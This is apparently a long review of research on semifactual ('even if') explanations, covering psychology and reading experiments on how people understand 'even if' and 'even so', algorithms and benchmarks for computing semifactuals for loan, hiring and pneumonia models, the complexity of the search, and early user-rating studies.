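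Handley and Feeney prefer an explanation based on the suppositional theory of conditionals, in which people suppose that the "if" clause is true, adjust their other beliefs to fit, and then judge how likely the main clause is. As Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues summarise the theory, a listener who hears "even if" understands that the speaker means to convey that the condition is false and the outcome true. The listener thus infers the facts from the speaker's intentions. In a reply to the commentators, Byrne (2008) considers why people imagine some possibilities more readily than others, which is close to what Handley and Feeney wanted explained.

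The two sides expect similar answers about seatbelts, so the inference experiments don't show which side is right. The disagreement could matter for explanations written by a program. If readers work out part of the meaning of "even if" from what they think the speaker intends, they may infer a point that nobody meant to make, for example when the program uses the phrase for every change that doesn't affect the output.

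### The runner and the painkillers

The best evidence on how people judge causes comes from a story about an Olympic runner. Boninger, Gleicher and Strathman (1994) used a version of it and found that people expected the runner to feel more regret about choosing one painkiller if the alternative had no side effects than if it had the same side effects. But they had no neutral comparison group, so the "if only" thought might have raised regret, or the "even if" thought might have lowered it. McCloy and Byrne (2002), in *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, added the missing groups.

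The 367 participants, undergraduates at Trinity College Dublin, imagined being a 400-metre runner who sprains an ankle the day before the race. The runner has to choose between two legal painkillers, a well-known one that causes nausea and drowsiness and a newer one whose side effects are not yet known. The runner takes the well-known drug, feels sick and tired, and comes fourth, a tenth of a second behind the bronze medallist.

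McCloy and Byrne then varied two things, which gave nine groups of about 40 people. One was a fact about the newer drug. Some participants read that other injured athletes had taken it without side effects, some read that those athletes had suffered the same side effects, and some read nothing about it. The other was a prompt. Participants completed a thought beginning "if only …", completed one beginning "even if …", or went straight on to the questions. Finally, everyone gave four ratings from 1 to 9: how much they regretted taking the older drug, how bad they felt about how things had turned out, how much they blamed themselves, and how far their decision had led to their missing a medal. The averages were:

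| Condition | Cause | Regret | Feeling bad | Self-blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: newer drug has the same side effects | 4.26 | 4.08 | 7.07 | 4.99 |
| Fact: none given | 5.25 | 5.73 | 7.16 | 5.24 |
| Fact: newer drug has no side effects | 6.23 | 6.78 | 7.06 | 5.25 |
| Prompt: "even if" | 4.82 | 5.29 | 6.68 | 4.85 |
| Prompt: none | 5.67 | 5.88 | 7.30 | 5.25 |
| Prompt: "if only" | 5.23 | 5.36 | 7.29 | 5.35 |

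Each row about a fact averages over all three prompts, and each row about a prompt averages over all three facts.

Learning that the other drug would have been just as bad lowered the rating of cause by about a point, and learning that it would have been harmless raised the rating by about the same amount. Completing an "even if" thought about the race lowered the rating by 0.85 compared with no prompt. Surprisingly, "if only" thoughts did not raise it, and the difference between the "even if" and "if only" groups was too small to be reliable. The effect of the "even if" prompt therefore appears only in comparison with people who had no prompt. Those people also spent less time thinking about the race before they rated it, so a group that wrote about what had actually happened would have made a better comparison.

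The prompts had no reliable effect on regret in the detailed results, although the paper's abstract says that generating "even if" thoughts decreases emotional reactions such as regret. Regret was affected by the fact about the newer drug, and the "even if" prompt reliably lowered only how bad people felt. McCloy and Byrne sensibly suggest that this is because the regret question was about the choice of drug, as was the fact, whereas people completed their "even if" thoughts with many different things, including the accident in training.

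These ratings are slightly relevant to Kenny and Huang's worry that telling refused applicants a change would not have helped makes their situation seem hopeless. People who learned that the other drug would have been no better felt about as bad as those who learned nothing, but regretted their choice much less. However, the race was imaginary and the athletes' next one might go better, whereas refused applicants are actually left without a loan.

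McCloy and Byrne's experiment comes closer than most to separating the effect of the fact from the effect of the words "even if". The participants who learned that the newer drug had the same side effects read this in an ordinary report about other athletes, without any "even if", and their ratings of cause still fell. So the fact can weaken a causal belief without the phrase. The effect of the phrase is harder to isolate because participants wrote their own endings, and anyone who writes "even if I had taken the other drug, I would have lost" supplies a fact along with the words. Participants also never read a finished "even if" sentence written by someone else, as a bank's customer would.

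An earlier paper, *Thinking about What Might Have Been*, gave a preliminary report of the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a second demonstration.

In their other main experiment, McCloy and Byrne asked 117 participants to complete "if only …" for one story and "even if …" for another. In one of the stories, Philip chooses one of three ice-cream sundaes and gets a rash from an ingredient in it. In some versions, one of the sundaes he turned down contained the same ingredient and the other did not. In those versions, 54% of the "even if" thoughts were about the sundae that would also have given him a rash, and 15% were about the safe one. Of the "if only" thoughts, 58% were about the safe sundae and 8% were about the one with the ingredient. People left to finish "even if" themselves mostly use it for outcomes that stay the same, although linguists can construct "even if" sentences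 about a changed outcome, such as "Even if he drank just a little, she would fire him".

### Making no difference and having no influence

The rating of 4.26 is lower than the others but still near the middle of the scale. Participants had good reason not to go lower, because the older drug did cause the runner's nausea, even though the newer one would have had the same effect. The question about "your decision to take the well-known drug" can be understood as comparing that drug with the newer one or with no drug at all, and the right answer depends on the comparison.

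Explanations of models have the same ambiguity. Byrne claims that, in general, people who think about how an event might have turned out the same judge the causal relation to be weaker. If this holds for semifactual explanations, a customer who reads one will believe that the key feature matters less to the model, but won't be able to tell from the wording whether that belief is correct.

Take again the toy hiring model, which hires anyone with a score of zero or more. An applicant who wants full-time, on-site work for under $5,000 scores 3. The employer could truthfully write either of these:

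- "Even if you had wanted to work remotely, we would still have hired you."
- "Even if you had asked for $5,000, we would still have hired you."

The place of work has no effect on anyone's score, so an applicant who stops thinking it matters after reading the statement about remote work has learned something true about the model. Salary does affect the score. Asking for $5,000 would have cut hers from 3 to 1, and she would still have received the offer only because she wanted full-time work. For a part-time applicant, the same request would lower the score from 1 to −1 and turn an offer into a refusal. If she tells a friend who wants part-time work that the employer doesn't care about salary, the friend may ask for too much and lose the job.

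She would be right that the higher salary would have made no difference to her own application, but mistaken to assume the same about other people's. McCloy and Byrne asked about one runner's decision in one race, so we can't tell from their results how often people generalize in this way. A study of explanations could find out by asking participants, after the statement about salary, whether salary affected this applicant's result and what the model would do with a part-time applicant who asked for $5,000. Mentioning the hidden feature might prevent the mistake, as in "Because you want full-time work, we would have hired you even if you had asked for $5,000."

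The pneumonia model, in which asthma lowers the predicted risk, is a harder case. Suppose a doctor who assumes that asthma raises it reads, "Even if this patient did not have asthma, the model would still class her as low-risk." If the doctor reacts as the participants did to the painkillers, she will decide that asthma affects the prediction less than she had thought. In a sense this brings her closer to the truth, since "no effect" lies between raising the risk and lowering it. But she now has less reason to check how asthma affects the prediction, and without checking she is unlikely to discover that it lowers the predicted risk.

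## Reading experiments: whether words that signal an exception make a surprising statement easier to follow

In the painkiller study, participants wrote their own "even if" thoughts, so the phrase always came with a fact, and the effects of the two can't be separated. Reading experiments can avoid this problem by showing people the same surprising statement with or without a concessive such as "even so", which signals that an expectation doesn't hold. Any difference in how people read the statement then comes from the phrase.

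### How researchers measure difficulty

The simplest measure is reading time. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word and hide the one before it. An eye tracker lets people read normally and records how long their eyes rest on each word and how often they jump back. Longer times and more jumps back usually mean that the reader had difficulty, but they don't show what the difficulty was.

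Researchers can also record voltages from electrodes on the scalp. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the recording shows a negative wave called the N400, which is larger when the word's meaning is unexpected. After "She buttered the", for example, "carpet" should produce a larger N400 than "toast". *Going the Extra Mile* (Brothers, Wlotko and colleagues, 2020) discusses later positive waves that can follow a word that violates a strong prediction. One of these, the P600, may reflect an effort to reinterpret the sentence. A small N400 shows that a reader was ready for a word, but she may still have misunderstood the sentence.

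### An exam and a celebration

In *Reversing expectations during discourse comprehension*, Xiang and Kuperberg (2015) used 180 short stories with four versions each. In one story, Elizabeth takes a history exam and either aces it or fails it. She then goes home and celebrates wildly, in a sentence that either begins with "Even so" or doesn't. Each participant read only one version of each story.

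In the first experiment, 27 people rated from 1 to 5 how naturally the last sentence followed from the others. In the second, 20 other people read the stories and answered a yes/no question after a quarter of them, such as whether Elizabeth cared how she did on the test.

To find the effect of "even so", Xiang and Kuperberg compared the two versions that make sense with each other, and did the same with the two that don't. They set the failed exam with "even so" against the aced exam without it, for example, so the events change along with the phrase. Grouping their results by event shows what the phrase does alone:

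| Events | Coherence without "even so" | Coherence with "even so" | Right answers without "even so" | Right answers with "even so" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She aces the exam and celebrates | 4.8 | 2.4 | 92% | 92% |
| She fails the exam and celebrates | 1.7 | 3.3 | 81% | 83% |

"Even so" nearly doubled the coherence rating of the surprising ending but hardly changed the share of right answers. With 20 readers, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. Connectives in general help people understand texts, according to the overview in *Can gestures speak louder than words?* (2025). But "because" introduces a reason, whereas "even so" only signals that celebrating is odd after a failed exam. A reader who wants to know whether Elizabeth cared about the exam needs something closer to the reason. Similarly, a customer who can't see why a bank refused her needs something closer to the reason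 for the refusal.

The phrase also halved the rating of the unsurprising ending. A program that attached "even so" or "even if" to every output that stayed the same might make many of its explanations sound worse.

The brain responses show that the phrase worked quickly. In the first experiment, "celebrated" produced a smaller N400 after a failed exam with "even so" than after an aced exam without it, and the N400 was larger still after a failed exam without it. "Even so" must therefore have made "celebrated" less unexpected after a failed exam, although Xiang and Kuperberg do not report a separate test of this difference. In the second experiment, where participants did not have to judge coherence, the two endings without the phrase produced similar N400s. "Even so" still reduced the response to the surprising ending, but the effect was only just reliable.

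Xiang and Kuperberg's explanation is that a plain sentence could continue in many ways, while "even so" narrows the possibilities to unexpected events. Other participants saw the stories cut off before the key word and wrote their own endings. When the intended ending was surprising, they wrote the exact word 3% of the time without "even so" and 31% of the time with it. Not everyone wrote a surprising ending after "even so". In one story, a stranger is following Alice home at night, and the last sentence begins "Even so, she felt". Five of ten people continued with "safe", but one wrote "uncomfortable".

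The advantage was gone by the end of the sentence. The last word of a story produced another, longer negative wave, which Xiang and Kuperberg attribute to the effort of checking whether the whole story makes sense. For surprising endings, this wave was about as large with "even so" as without it, and both were larger than for an ordinary story without the phrase. The phrase prepared readers for the surprising word, but they still had to make sense of what happened.

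### Slower reading in Italian and Chinese

Britton, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *On the influence of discourse connectives on the predictions of humans*, translated the stories into Italian and Mandarin Chinese. They analysed data from 133 Italian speakers and 120 Chinese speakers, who read the stories word by word at their own pace and rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 7. As in English, people rated surprising endings as more plausible with "even so" than without it. But they read the end of the sentence more slowly when the sentence contained the phrase.

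This doesn't necessarily contradict the N400 results. Xiang and Kuperberg showed each word of the last sentence for a fixed time, so participants couldn't slow down, and the N400 reflects only the first half-second after a word appears. Britton and colleagues suggest that reversing an expectation takes extra work, which slows reading, but that people still find the story more plausible once they have finished it. The task may have added to the delay, since participants knew they would rate each story and may have paused at the last word to decide.

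Some of the delay for Chinese readers may come from the particular phrase. The Chinese equivalent of "even so" is rare, and Britton and colleagues also tested a much more common word that means "but" or "however". With that word, Chinese readers took no longer to read the end of a surprising sentence than they did with no connective, and they still rated the story as more plausible. But Italian readers were as slow with "however" as with "even so". "Even if" is an everyday phrase in English, so the Chinese result for "even so" may overstate how much "even if" would slow an English reader.

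### The cost of the signal

Other researchers have compared concessive connectives with causal ones such as "therefore". Scholman, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Part Discourse Markers in Chinese*, describe experiments by Köhne-Fuetterer and colleagues. In one story, Marc wants a snack and feels like something sweet. When the next sentence began with "However", participants quickly expected him to get something savoury. The concessive connective also produced a larger P600 than a causal one, and participants understood the concessive stories less well.

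Britton and colleagues report that the late positive wave appeared at the connective itself in both English and German. Readers seem to start the extra work as soon as they see the connective, before they know what the exception is. The lower comprehension is harder to attribute to the word "however", because the events in the stories also differ. Marc gets the sweet snack he wanted in the causal story but not in the concessive one.

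Scholman and colleagues adapted these stories to test whether an earlier signal would help. In one, Liu Wen has designed two tattoos, one with plants and one with a nautical theme. His girlfriend thinks the plants are special, but he chooses a boat. In Chinese, a writer can put "although" before the girlfriend's opinion as well as "but" before his choice. The researchers recruited 80 people for a first experiment and 120 for a second, which used shorter stories. "Although" did not make people read "but" or the words just after it reliably faster in either experiment.

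Every version contained "but" or its causal counterpart "so", so these experiments measured only the effect of adding a second signal. They also found no reliable overall difference in reading time between concessive and causal stories, which suggests that the extra effort is not inevitable. A second signal may work differently in English. Scholman and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwab and Liu in which English speakers read the words after "but" faster if "true" or "sure" appeared earlier in the passage.

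Explanations also often contain two signals, as in "Even if you had asked for $10,000, we would still have refused you." The Chinese and English results suggest different answers about whether "still" gives further help to a reader who has already seen "even if".

### From "even so" to "even if"

"Even so" refers to something the writer has presented as fact. A bank could write, "You asked for only $10,000. Even so, the model rejected your application." This has the same structure as Elizabeth's story, and the experiments suggest that a surprised customer would find it more coherent than the same two sentences without "even so". But the message describes the customer's actual application, so it is not a semifactual explanation.

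"Even if you had asked for $10,000, we would have refused you" makes the reader imagine a different application, an extra step that none of these experiments included. Santamaría, Espino and Byrne did use "even if", but they timed how quickly people read a later sentence, not how easily they read the conditional. Eye-tracking evidence on "even" by itself shows that readers begin to use the contrast it signals while they are still reading the sentence, but later than with "only", probably because "even" also marks something as unlikely.

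A phrase can prepare readers only for what comes after it. In Xiang and Kuperberg's stories, "even so" came before the surprising event, and the word "celebrated" became easier to process. In a bank's letter, it is less clear which word should benefit. The customer already knows that the bank refused her, so "refused" may not surprise her. The combination of a refusal with a loan of $10,000 surprises her, and she can't recognise it until she has read both halves of the sentence. The bank could also put the refusal first, as in "We would have refused you even if you had asked for $10,000." An experiment on explanations would need to test both orders, because the benefit found with "even so" might appear in only one of them.

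### Readers who do not share the expectation

Rich and Harris (2022), in *Global expectations mediate local constraint*, tracked the eyes of students reading sentences such as "Although the soccer player hadn't practiced recently, she scored a goal." In other versions, the player had practiced, so the goal was expected. The first experiment had 48 students and the second had 52.

When the ending confirmed the expectation, the students looked back at the "although" clause about half the time, compared with 27% when the ending was surprising. In the second experiment, they spent an average of 736 milliseconds rereading that clause, compared with 267 when the ending was surprising. Rich and Harris had no version without "although", so they can't show that the word made a surprising ending easier to read. Their results do show that it makes a sentence harder to read when the ending is expected.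 *Causal inference* (2023) describes brain responses that fit this. Xu and colleagues found a larger N400 followed by a P600 when the events in a sentence did not fit the relation that its connective signalled.

A reader may also see no connection between the two halves of a sentence. *Implicit Causality and Pronoun Resolution in Intersubjective Discourse Relations* (2022) reports a self-paced reading experiment in Chinese, using sentences like "Although Ahui has a talent for language, he doesn't like learning driving." People had trouble with "driving" at first, but within a few words they accepted it as readily as they did "English" in its place. The researchers think this is because readers quickly adopt the speaker's point of view. A bank's customer who reads "Even if you had rented your home, we would have accepted you" may just as quickly accept that renting normally counts against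 people, whether or not it does.

Readers may also fail to notice that a concessive is out of place. In the French experiments in *How Robust Is Discourse Processing for Native Readers?* (2022), wrongly used concessives disrupted reading less than wrongly used causal connectives did. Xiang and Kuperberg's participants did give low ratings to an unnecessary "even so", but they had been asked to judge how well the sentences fitted together, unlike someone skimming a letter from the bank.

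The pneumonia model, in which asthma lowers the predicted risk, shows why a sentence can be easy to read without helping the reader understand the model. A doctor who considers asthma dangerous should have no trouble with "The model rates her low-risk even though she has asthma", because the wording fits what the doctor already believes. A developer who knows how the model treats asthma might stop and reread it, as the students did when the soccer player had practiced. Judged by reading times, the sentence would seem to work better for the doctor, although the developer is the one who understands the model.

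## How semifactuals are computed and tested by machine

Mark asked for $20,000, and the bank's model would also have accepted $21,000, $40,000 or $65,000. Each amount gives a true "even if" statement, and changes to other features, such as the repayment period, may give more. The program that generates the explanation has to pick one, and its choice limits what Mark can learn, however well the bank words the sentence.

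### The search problem

Aryal and Keane turn their 2026 definition into a search. Starting from the actual input q, the program looks for an input x that maximizes the difference on the key feature, |xₖ − qₖ|, and minimizes the sum of all other differences. The output must stay the same, and x must be plausible, meaning that a statistical model of the data rates it about as likely as real inputs.

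A counterfactual search can stop at the smallest change that alters the output, but a semifactual search may have no natural stopping point. If an applicant's credit score is so low that the model would refuse her any loan, the program can keep cutting the requested amount until it reaches one dollar. "Even if you had asked for one dollar, we would have refused you" is true but absurd, and only the plausibility requirement rules it out.

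### Retrieving a real case near the boundary

A program can ensure that its example is realistic by taking it from recorded cases. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, used data on 127 people in Dublin pubs one evening in February 2005. The records gave each person's weight, gender, last meal, hours of drinking and units of alcohol, and whether a breathalyser put them over a legal limit. The system classified a new person by a vote among the three most similar people on record. To convince a man that he was over the limit, it showed him someone who had drunk less or weighed more and was also over the limit.

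An earlier system needed an expert to specify how convincing each difference would be, separately for every feature and class. KLEOR needs only the similarity scores that the classifier already uses:

1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar person on record with the opposite result.
2. Among people with the same result as the new person, keep those who lie between him and that neighbour.
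3. Return the one most similar to the unlike neighbour, and so closest to the decision boundary.

Cummins and Bridge tried three versions. Sim-Miss skips the second step. Global-Sim keeps only people who are more similar to the new person than the unlike neighbour is. Attr-Sim compares them feature by feature and keeps the people who are more similar on the most features. When nobody qualified, the program showed the most similar person with the same result. Over 4,200 test queries, this happened 20% of the time with Sim-Miss, 41% with Global-Sim and 24% with Attr-Sim.

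The retrieved person's result comes from a breathalyser, and the classifier might predict a different one. Suppose a woman just over the limit closely resembles two people just under it. If the system classified someone exactly like her, their two votes would outweigh hers. The statement "Even if you had been like her, the model would have put you over the limit" would then be false, although she really was over the limit. Cummins and Bridge also warn that people with wrongly recorded results tend to lie near the boundary, where KLEOR searches. Cummins and Bridge's stated aim was to convince users that a prediction is correct, which is different from showing how the system reached it. To make a true statement about the model, a developer has to run it on the retrieved case.

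### Retrieving the most distant case

Aryal and Keane proposed a simpler method, Most Distant Neighbour, in their 2023 survey. It ignores cases from the other class. For each feature in turn, it splits the cases that share the query's class into those with higher values and those with lower values. It then gives each case a score:

score = (features that match the query ÷ all features) + (difference on the key feature ÷ largest such difference in the group)

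The program returns the case with the highest score on any feature. Numerical values count as matching if they differ by at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

Suppose applications have five features and the largest loan the bank has accepted is $80,000, which is $60,000 more than Mark requested. One accepted applicant asked for $65,000 and matches Mark on the other four features, so her score is 4/5 + 45,000/60,000 = 1.55. The applicant who asked for $80,000 has a much better credit score than Mark and matches him on the other three features. His score is 3/5 + 1 = 1.6, so the program returns him. If the bank then told Mark, "Even if you had asked for $80,000, we would have accepted you", that would be false, because the model would refuse him at $70,000.

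On three of the seven datasets in Aryal and Keane's own tests, every case the method returned differed from the query on more than two features. They later divided the score by the number of features that differ. In the example, this leaves the $65,000 applicant at 1.55 and cuts the other score to 0.8, so the program now returns the better case.

### Adding what the customer would gain

A customer may not want a large change. Someone approved for a loan might like to know that she could work fewer hours and still be approved, but has little use for hearing that she could work more. S-GEN, a method Kenny and Huang introduced in 2023, therefore scores each change by its gain, which is the new situation's value to the customer.

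The method looks for m different suggestions at once. If aᵢ is one suggested change to the application x, the program maximises

(1/m) Σᵢ P(x, aᵢ) · G(x, aᵢ) + γR

Here G is the gain, P is the plausibility of the change, R is the average distance between suggestions, and γ sets the weight given to variety. Multiplying gain by plausibility keeps a very implausible suggestion from scoring highly on gain alone. The program also requires that inputs close to each suggestion receive the favourable output. In Kenny and Huang's example, a borrower learns that she could triple her loan but then needs six months to find a house. She should still be able to triple the loan if she takes out another credit card in the meantime.

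In one version, the program also uses a structural causal model, a set of equations for how the features affect each other. If a borrower earned less, for instance, her ratio of debt to income would rise, so the program raises the ratio too before it runs the classifier. When the equations are unknown, another version uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates.

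Kenny and Huang compared the version without causal equations with three adapted competing methods on three datasets. It scored best on gain, plausibility, robustness and variety. But it was built to maximise those quantities, and "gain" in these tests was the distance between the original input and the suggestion, within limits on which changes were allowed. Measuring real gain would require specifying what each customer wants.

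### Finding the hidden feature

None of these methods identifies what keeps the output the same. Aryal and Keane's 2026 method, Informative Semi-Factuals, is meant to do so by tracking how much each feature contributes to the model's output as the input changes.

For example, the hiring model from earlier refuses only people who want part-time work and ask for $5,000 or more. If the four combinations of contract and salary are equally common, it hires three-quarters of applicants. Each feature's contribution can be calculated with Shapley values, a method from game theory that reveals an applicant's features one at a time, records how each changes the chance of being hired, and averages those changes over the possible orders.

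For a full-time applicant who asks for less than $5,000, revealing the contract first raises the chance from 3/4 to 1. Revealing it after the salary adds nothing, because the low salary has already raised the chance to 1. The contract's contribution is the average of 1/4 and 0, or 1/8. If she asks for $5,000 or more, revealing the contract first still adds 1/4, but revealing it after the salary adds 1/2, because the high salary has lowered the chance to 1/2. The contract's contribution is then 3/8.

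| Contribution | She asks for under $5,000 | She asks for $5,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | +1/8 | −1/8 |
| Full-time contract | +1/8 | +3/8 |

Her contract is the same in both columns, but it contributes three times as much when the salary counts against her. Aryal and Keane call it a seesaw when the key feature weakens while a hidden feature strengthens.

Their program generates candidate semifactuals with a genetic algorithm that balances the two aims of the search problem and enforces the two conditions. It then draws a straight line from the query q to each candidate s:

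x(t) = (1 − t)q + ts, with t running from 0 to 1

If φⱼ(t) is the contribution of feature j at point t, the trend of that contribution is

Tⱼ = ∫₀¹ (dφⱼ/dt) dt

Tⱼ is feature j's contribution at the end of the line minus its contribution at the start. The key feature k must weaken, so Tₖ has to fall below a negative threshold ε. The hidden feature is the one, other than k, with the largest Tⱼ. The program repeats this with every feature as the key feature and keeps the semifactual whose key feature weakens most.

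The program estimates the trend from ten points along the line using Kendall's tau, a statistic between −1 and 1 that measures how consistently a series rises or falls. The threshold was −0.3. Tau ignores the size of each step, so a contribution that rises slightly at every step scores as high as one that rises sharply. The explanation may therefore use a feature that hardly matters.

Aryal and Keane also use only each feature's "main effect", which leaves out what two features contribute jointly. This removes the seesaw in the hiring example, because the contract's main effect is 1/4 in both columns. If a hidden feature's own value stays fixed, its main effect can change only when three or more features interact. So the method could miss the simplest kind of hidden feature, where one feature makes up for another.

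In one explanation from the method, a refused customer reads that the bank would have rejected her even at $1,397, "because your Age is 57". The program had found that age's contribution rose along the line. It had not checked whether the model would have accepted a younger applicant, which the word "because" suggests and a surprised customer would want to know.

### Benchmarks

Some methods use a counterfactual as a guide, as KLEOR does with its nearest unlike neighbour, while others, such as Most Distant Neighbour and S-GEN, do without one. To find out whether the guide helps, Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, ran four methods of each type on seven datasets and scored the results on five measures:

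- distance: how far the semifactual lies from the query (farther is better);
- plausibility: how close it lies to a real case;
- confusability: how easily one could mistake it for a member of the other class (less is better);
- robustness: whether a slight change to the query leaves the semifactual much the same;
- sparsity: how few features it changes.

Overall, the guided and unguided methods alternated in the ranking, so guidance gave no general advantage. These are the ranks, out of eight, of the three best methods:

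| Method | Guided by a counterfactual? | Distance | Plausibility | Confusability | Robustness | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Distant Neighbour | no | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C2C-VAE | yes | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Local-Region | no | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

C2C-VAE uses a neural network to move the query part of the way towards a case in the other class. Local-Region fits a simple model to the cases around the query and returns the case among them that only just belongs to the query's class.

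No method did well on every measure, partly because the aims conflict. An input that has moved a long way towards the boundary is easier to confuse with the other class. A method can also score well on some measures by barely changing the input. DSER, designed to explain why a model declines to make a prediction, changed the fewest features on most datasets and was among the most robust methods. It also moved inputs the shortest distance on all seven datasets, so many of its "even if" statements would probably be unsurprising.

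The guided methods C2C-VAE, PIECE and DiCE gave more robust results as a group than the unguided methods. KLEOR is also guided, but it was the least robust method on six of the seven datasets. Methods that retrieve real cases, including KLEOR, gave more plausible results than those that generate new inputs.

Before testing their 2026 method, Aryal and Keane checked whether good semifactuals from the eight older methods showed the seesaw. It appeared in 9,175 of 10,300 (89%). They then compared the new method with the best result from the older ones on about 38,000 queries from five datasets. The new method produced the seesaw more often on every dataset, and almost always on four of them. It also scored better on sparsity and on a measure of how clearly the semifactual belongs to the query's class, and better on distance and plausibility on most datasets.

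The method selects semifactuals that show the seesaw pattern, so a high rate of that pattern confirms that the program works as designed but doesn't show that it identifies the right hidden feature. Researchers could test this on models like the hiring model, where they know which feature keeps the output the same. The benchmark measures also don't involve people, so a high score is no evidence that the explanations would help anyone understand the model better.

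### How hard the search is

Alfano and colleagues study the search for the farthest input with the same output in models with yes/no features. They state it as a question with a yes or no answer:

Given a model M, an input x and a number k, is there an input y such that d(x, y) ≥ k and M(y) = M(x)?

Here d(x, y) is the number of features on which the two inputs differ. For a perceptron, a model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, a program can answer quickly by first changing the features that move the total least toward the threshold. The hiring model is a perceptron, so the program would first change the full-time applicant's place of work, which brings her total no closer to the threshold, and then her salary. It would stop there, because changing the contract as well would lose her the job.

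The search is also quick for decision trees and for a broader class of flow charts in which no path repeats a question. For neural networks with hidden layers, it is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed answer by running the network once, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion possible inputs. Searching for the nearest counterfactual is also quick for these simple models and NP-complete for these networks.

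The difficulty also depends on how a semifactual is defined. In their 2026 overview, Artelt and colleagues list results for the rival definition, which treats a semifactual as the smallest sufficient set of features. For the flow charts, finding such a set is NP-complete, although finding the farthest input is easy. For neural networks, finding the set is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed set means considering every possible value of the remaining features.

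Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. The proof covers three kinds of model with yes/no features: neural networks with a single hidden layer, combinations of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Artelt and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of semifactuals.

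These results are about finding the farthest semifactual, not just any true one. If a program stops at $40,000 when Mark could have borrowed $65,000, "Even if you had asked for $40,000, we would have accepted you" is still true, and the bank can confirm it by running the model once. The bank needs the farthest semifactual only if it wants to tell him the most he could have borrowed. If all his other features are held fixed, the program can easily find that amount by trying every option.

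### A true statement that misleads

Suppose that the bank's model is a small decision tree, in which the credit score an applicant needs depends on the size of the loan:

| Loan amount | Credit score needed | Output for Mark (550) |
|---|---|---|
| up to $30,000 | 500 | accept |
| over $30,000, up to $50,000 | 600 | refuse |
| over $50,000, under $70,000 | 540 | accept |
| $70,000 or more | 700 | refuse |

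A model could learn such a pattern if most people who had borrowed more than $50,000 had put up their houses as security and the data did not include this. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the pattern would be real, but the reason for it would be missing from the model's inputs.

The semifactual "Even if you had asked for $65,000, we would have accepted you" is true, changes one feature by a large amount, and describes a plausible loan. But when Mark reads it and applies for $35,000 to be prudent, he is turned down. The statement also doesn't show the strangest thing about the model, which is that it refuses a range of loan amounts between two ranges it accepts.

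Most Distant Neighbour could easily return the $65,000 loan, since it ignores refused applicants. S-GEN checks inputs close to its suggestion, so it could miss a refusal at $35,000, which is far from $65,000. Global-Sim would do better if the records contain a refused applicant who resembles Mark and asked for $35,000. It would then have to choose someone more similar to Mark than that applicant is, such as an accepted applicant who asked for $30,000. Cummins and Bridge added this condition because Sim-Miss can go wrong when a class has gaps. A counterfactual guide can therefore prevent an error that none of the five benchmark measures would detect.

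Informative Semi-Factuals would place about half of its points between $20,000 and $65,000 among the refusals, but the program uses these points only to calculate contributions. It requires the same output only at the end of the line. Its trend test might reject this semifactual, because the contribution of the loan amount would fall and then rise again, but the test could miss a narrower band of refusals.

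A check over the whole range would prevent the mistake. With Mark's other features fixed, the bank would confirm that

M(amount, other features) = accept, for every amount from $20,000 to $65,000

Checking every whole-dollar amount takes 45,001 runs of the model, which is trivial for a computer. For a decision tree, the program needs to try only one amount in each band, because the output can't change within a band. Testing only every $5,000 would be riskier because it could miss a narrow gap. If the bank had built the model so that asking for more never helps, acceptance at $65,000 would guarantee acceptance at every smaller amount, so no further checks would be needed.

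Here the check fails at the first amount above $30,000. The bank could then tell Mark, "We would have accepted any amount up to $30,000", and its developers would know to investigate the failure. If an explanation changes several features at once, the program has to check every combination of values within the stated ranges. The ranges that Dandl and colleagues computed for a customer's loan amount and duration are meant to hold for every such combination.

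### Reward models and learning agents

Researchers have begun to compute semifactuals for systems other than those that classify loan applicants or patients, including reward models, which score a language model's responses during training so that it learns to give answers people prefer. Given two responses to the same prompt, a reward model in effect picks the one it scores higher. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024), Jiang, Bewley and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each response along 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. A rewritten response was a semifactual if the reward model's choice stayed the same and a counterfactual if it switched.

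In Jiang and colleagues' example, a user asks for advice about a school exam. A vaguer version of the preferred response earned a lower reward but still beat the rejected response, while a version that encouraged cheating lost to it. Like the higher salary in the hiring model, vagueness counted against the response without changing the choice. The explanation "Even if the response had been vaguer, the model would have preferred it" could lead a developer to think that helpfulness doesn't matter, unless it also gives the two rewards. The researchers look for patterns across many comparisons, which is a better way to find out how much each attribute matters. They count any rewrite that leaves the preference unchanged as a semifactual, however large or small the edit.

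*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) studies agents that learn by trial and error and act over many steps. Because these agents act over time, a semifactual can concern the past or the future. A farmer might learn that more rain last month would not have raised the yield, which explains an outcome, or that more watering next month will not raise it, which is closer to a forecast. The paper uses a separate search program for each kind. Both programs look for a situation only a few steps away in which the agent would choose the same action, and they favour routes the agent would be likely to take. Extra fertiliser the day before harvest would make a poor example, because no sensible agent would apply it then. In two test environments, the programs found situations that were easier to reach and more typical of the agent's behaviour than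 those S-GEN found.

A language model can also write "even if" sentences about its own outputs when a user asks for an explanation. It can write them without running any of these searches, so they may be fluent but false. A developer can test a sentence by changing the prompt as it describes and rerunning the model, several times if the answers vary.

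## Rating and choice studies: when people say "even if" explanations are useful

A developer can check whether an "even if" explanation is true by rerunning the model, but has to ask people whether it is useful. In three recent studies, participants judged "even if" explanations of loan decisions. Several older studies tested a similar kind of explanation for drink-driving limits and hospital admissions. All of these studies measured how useful or convincing people said the explanations were, not what people learned from them.

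### Six loan applications

Kenny and Huang expected people to prefer semifactuals to counterfactuals when the outcome was good. They recruited 15 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants read about six loan applicants, three accepted and three refused. For each applicant, they rated a semifactual and a counterfactual that a bank clerk could give, each from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

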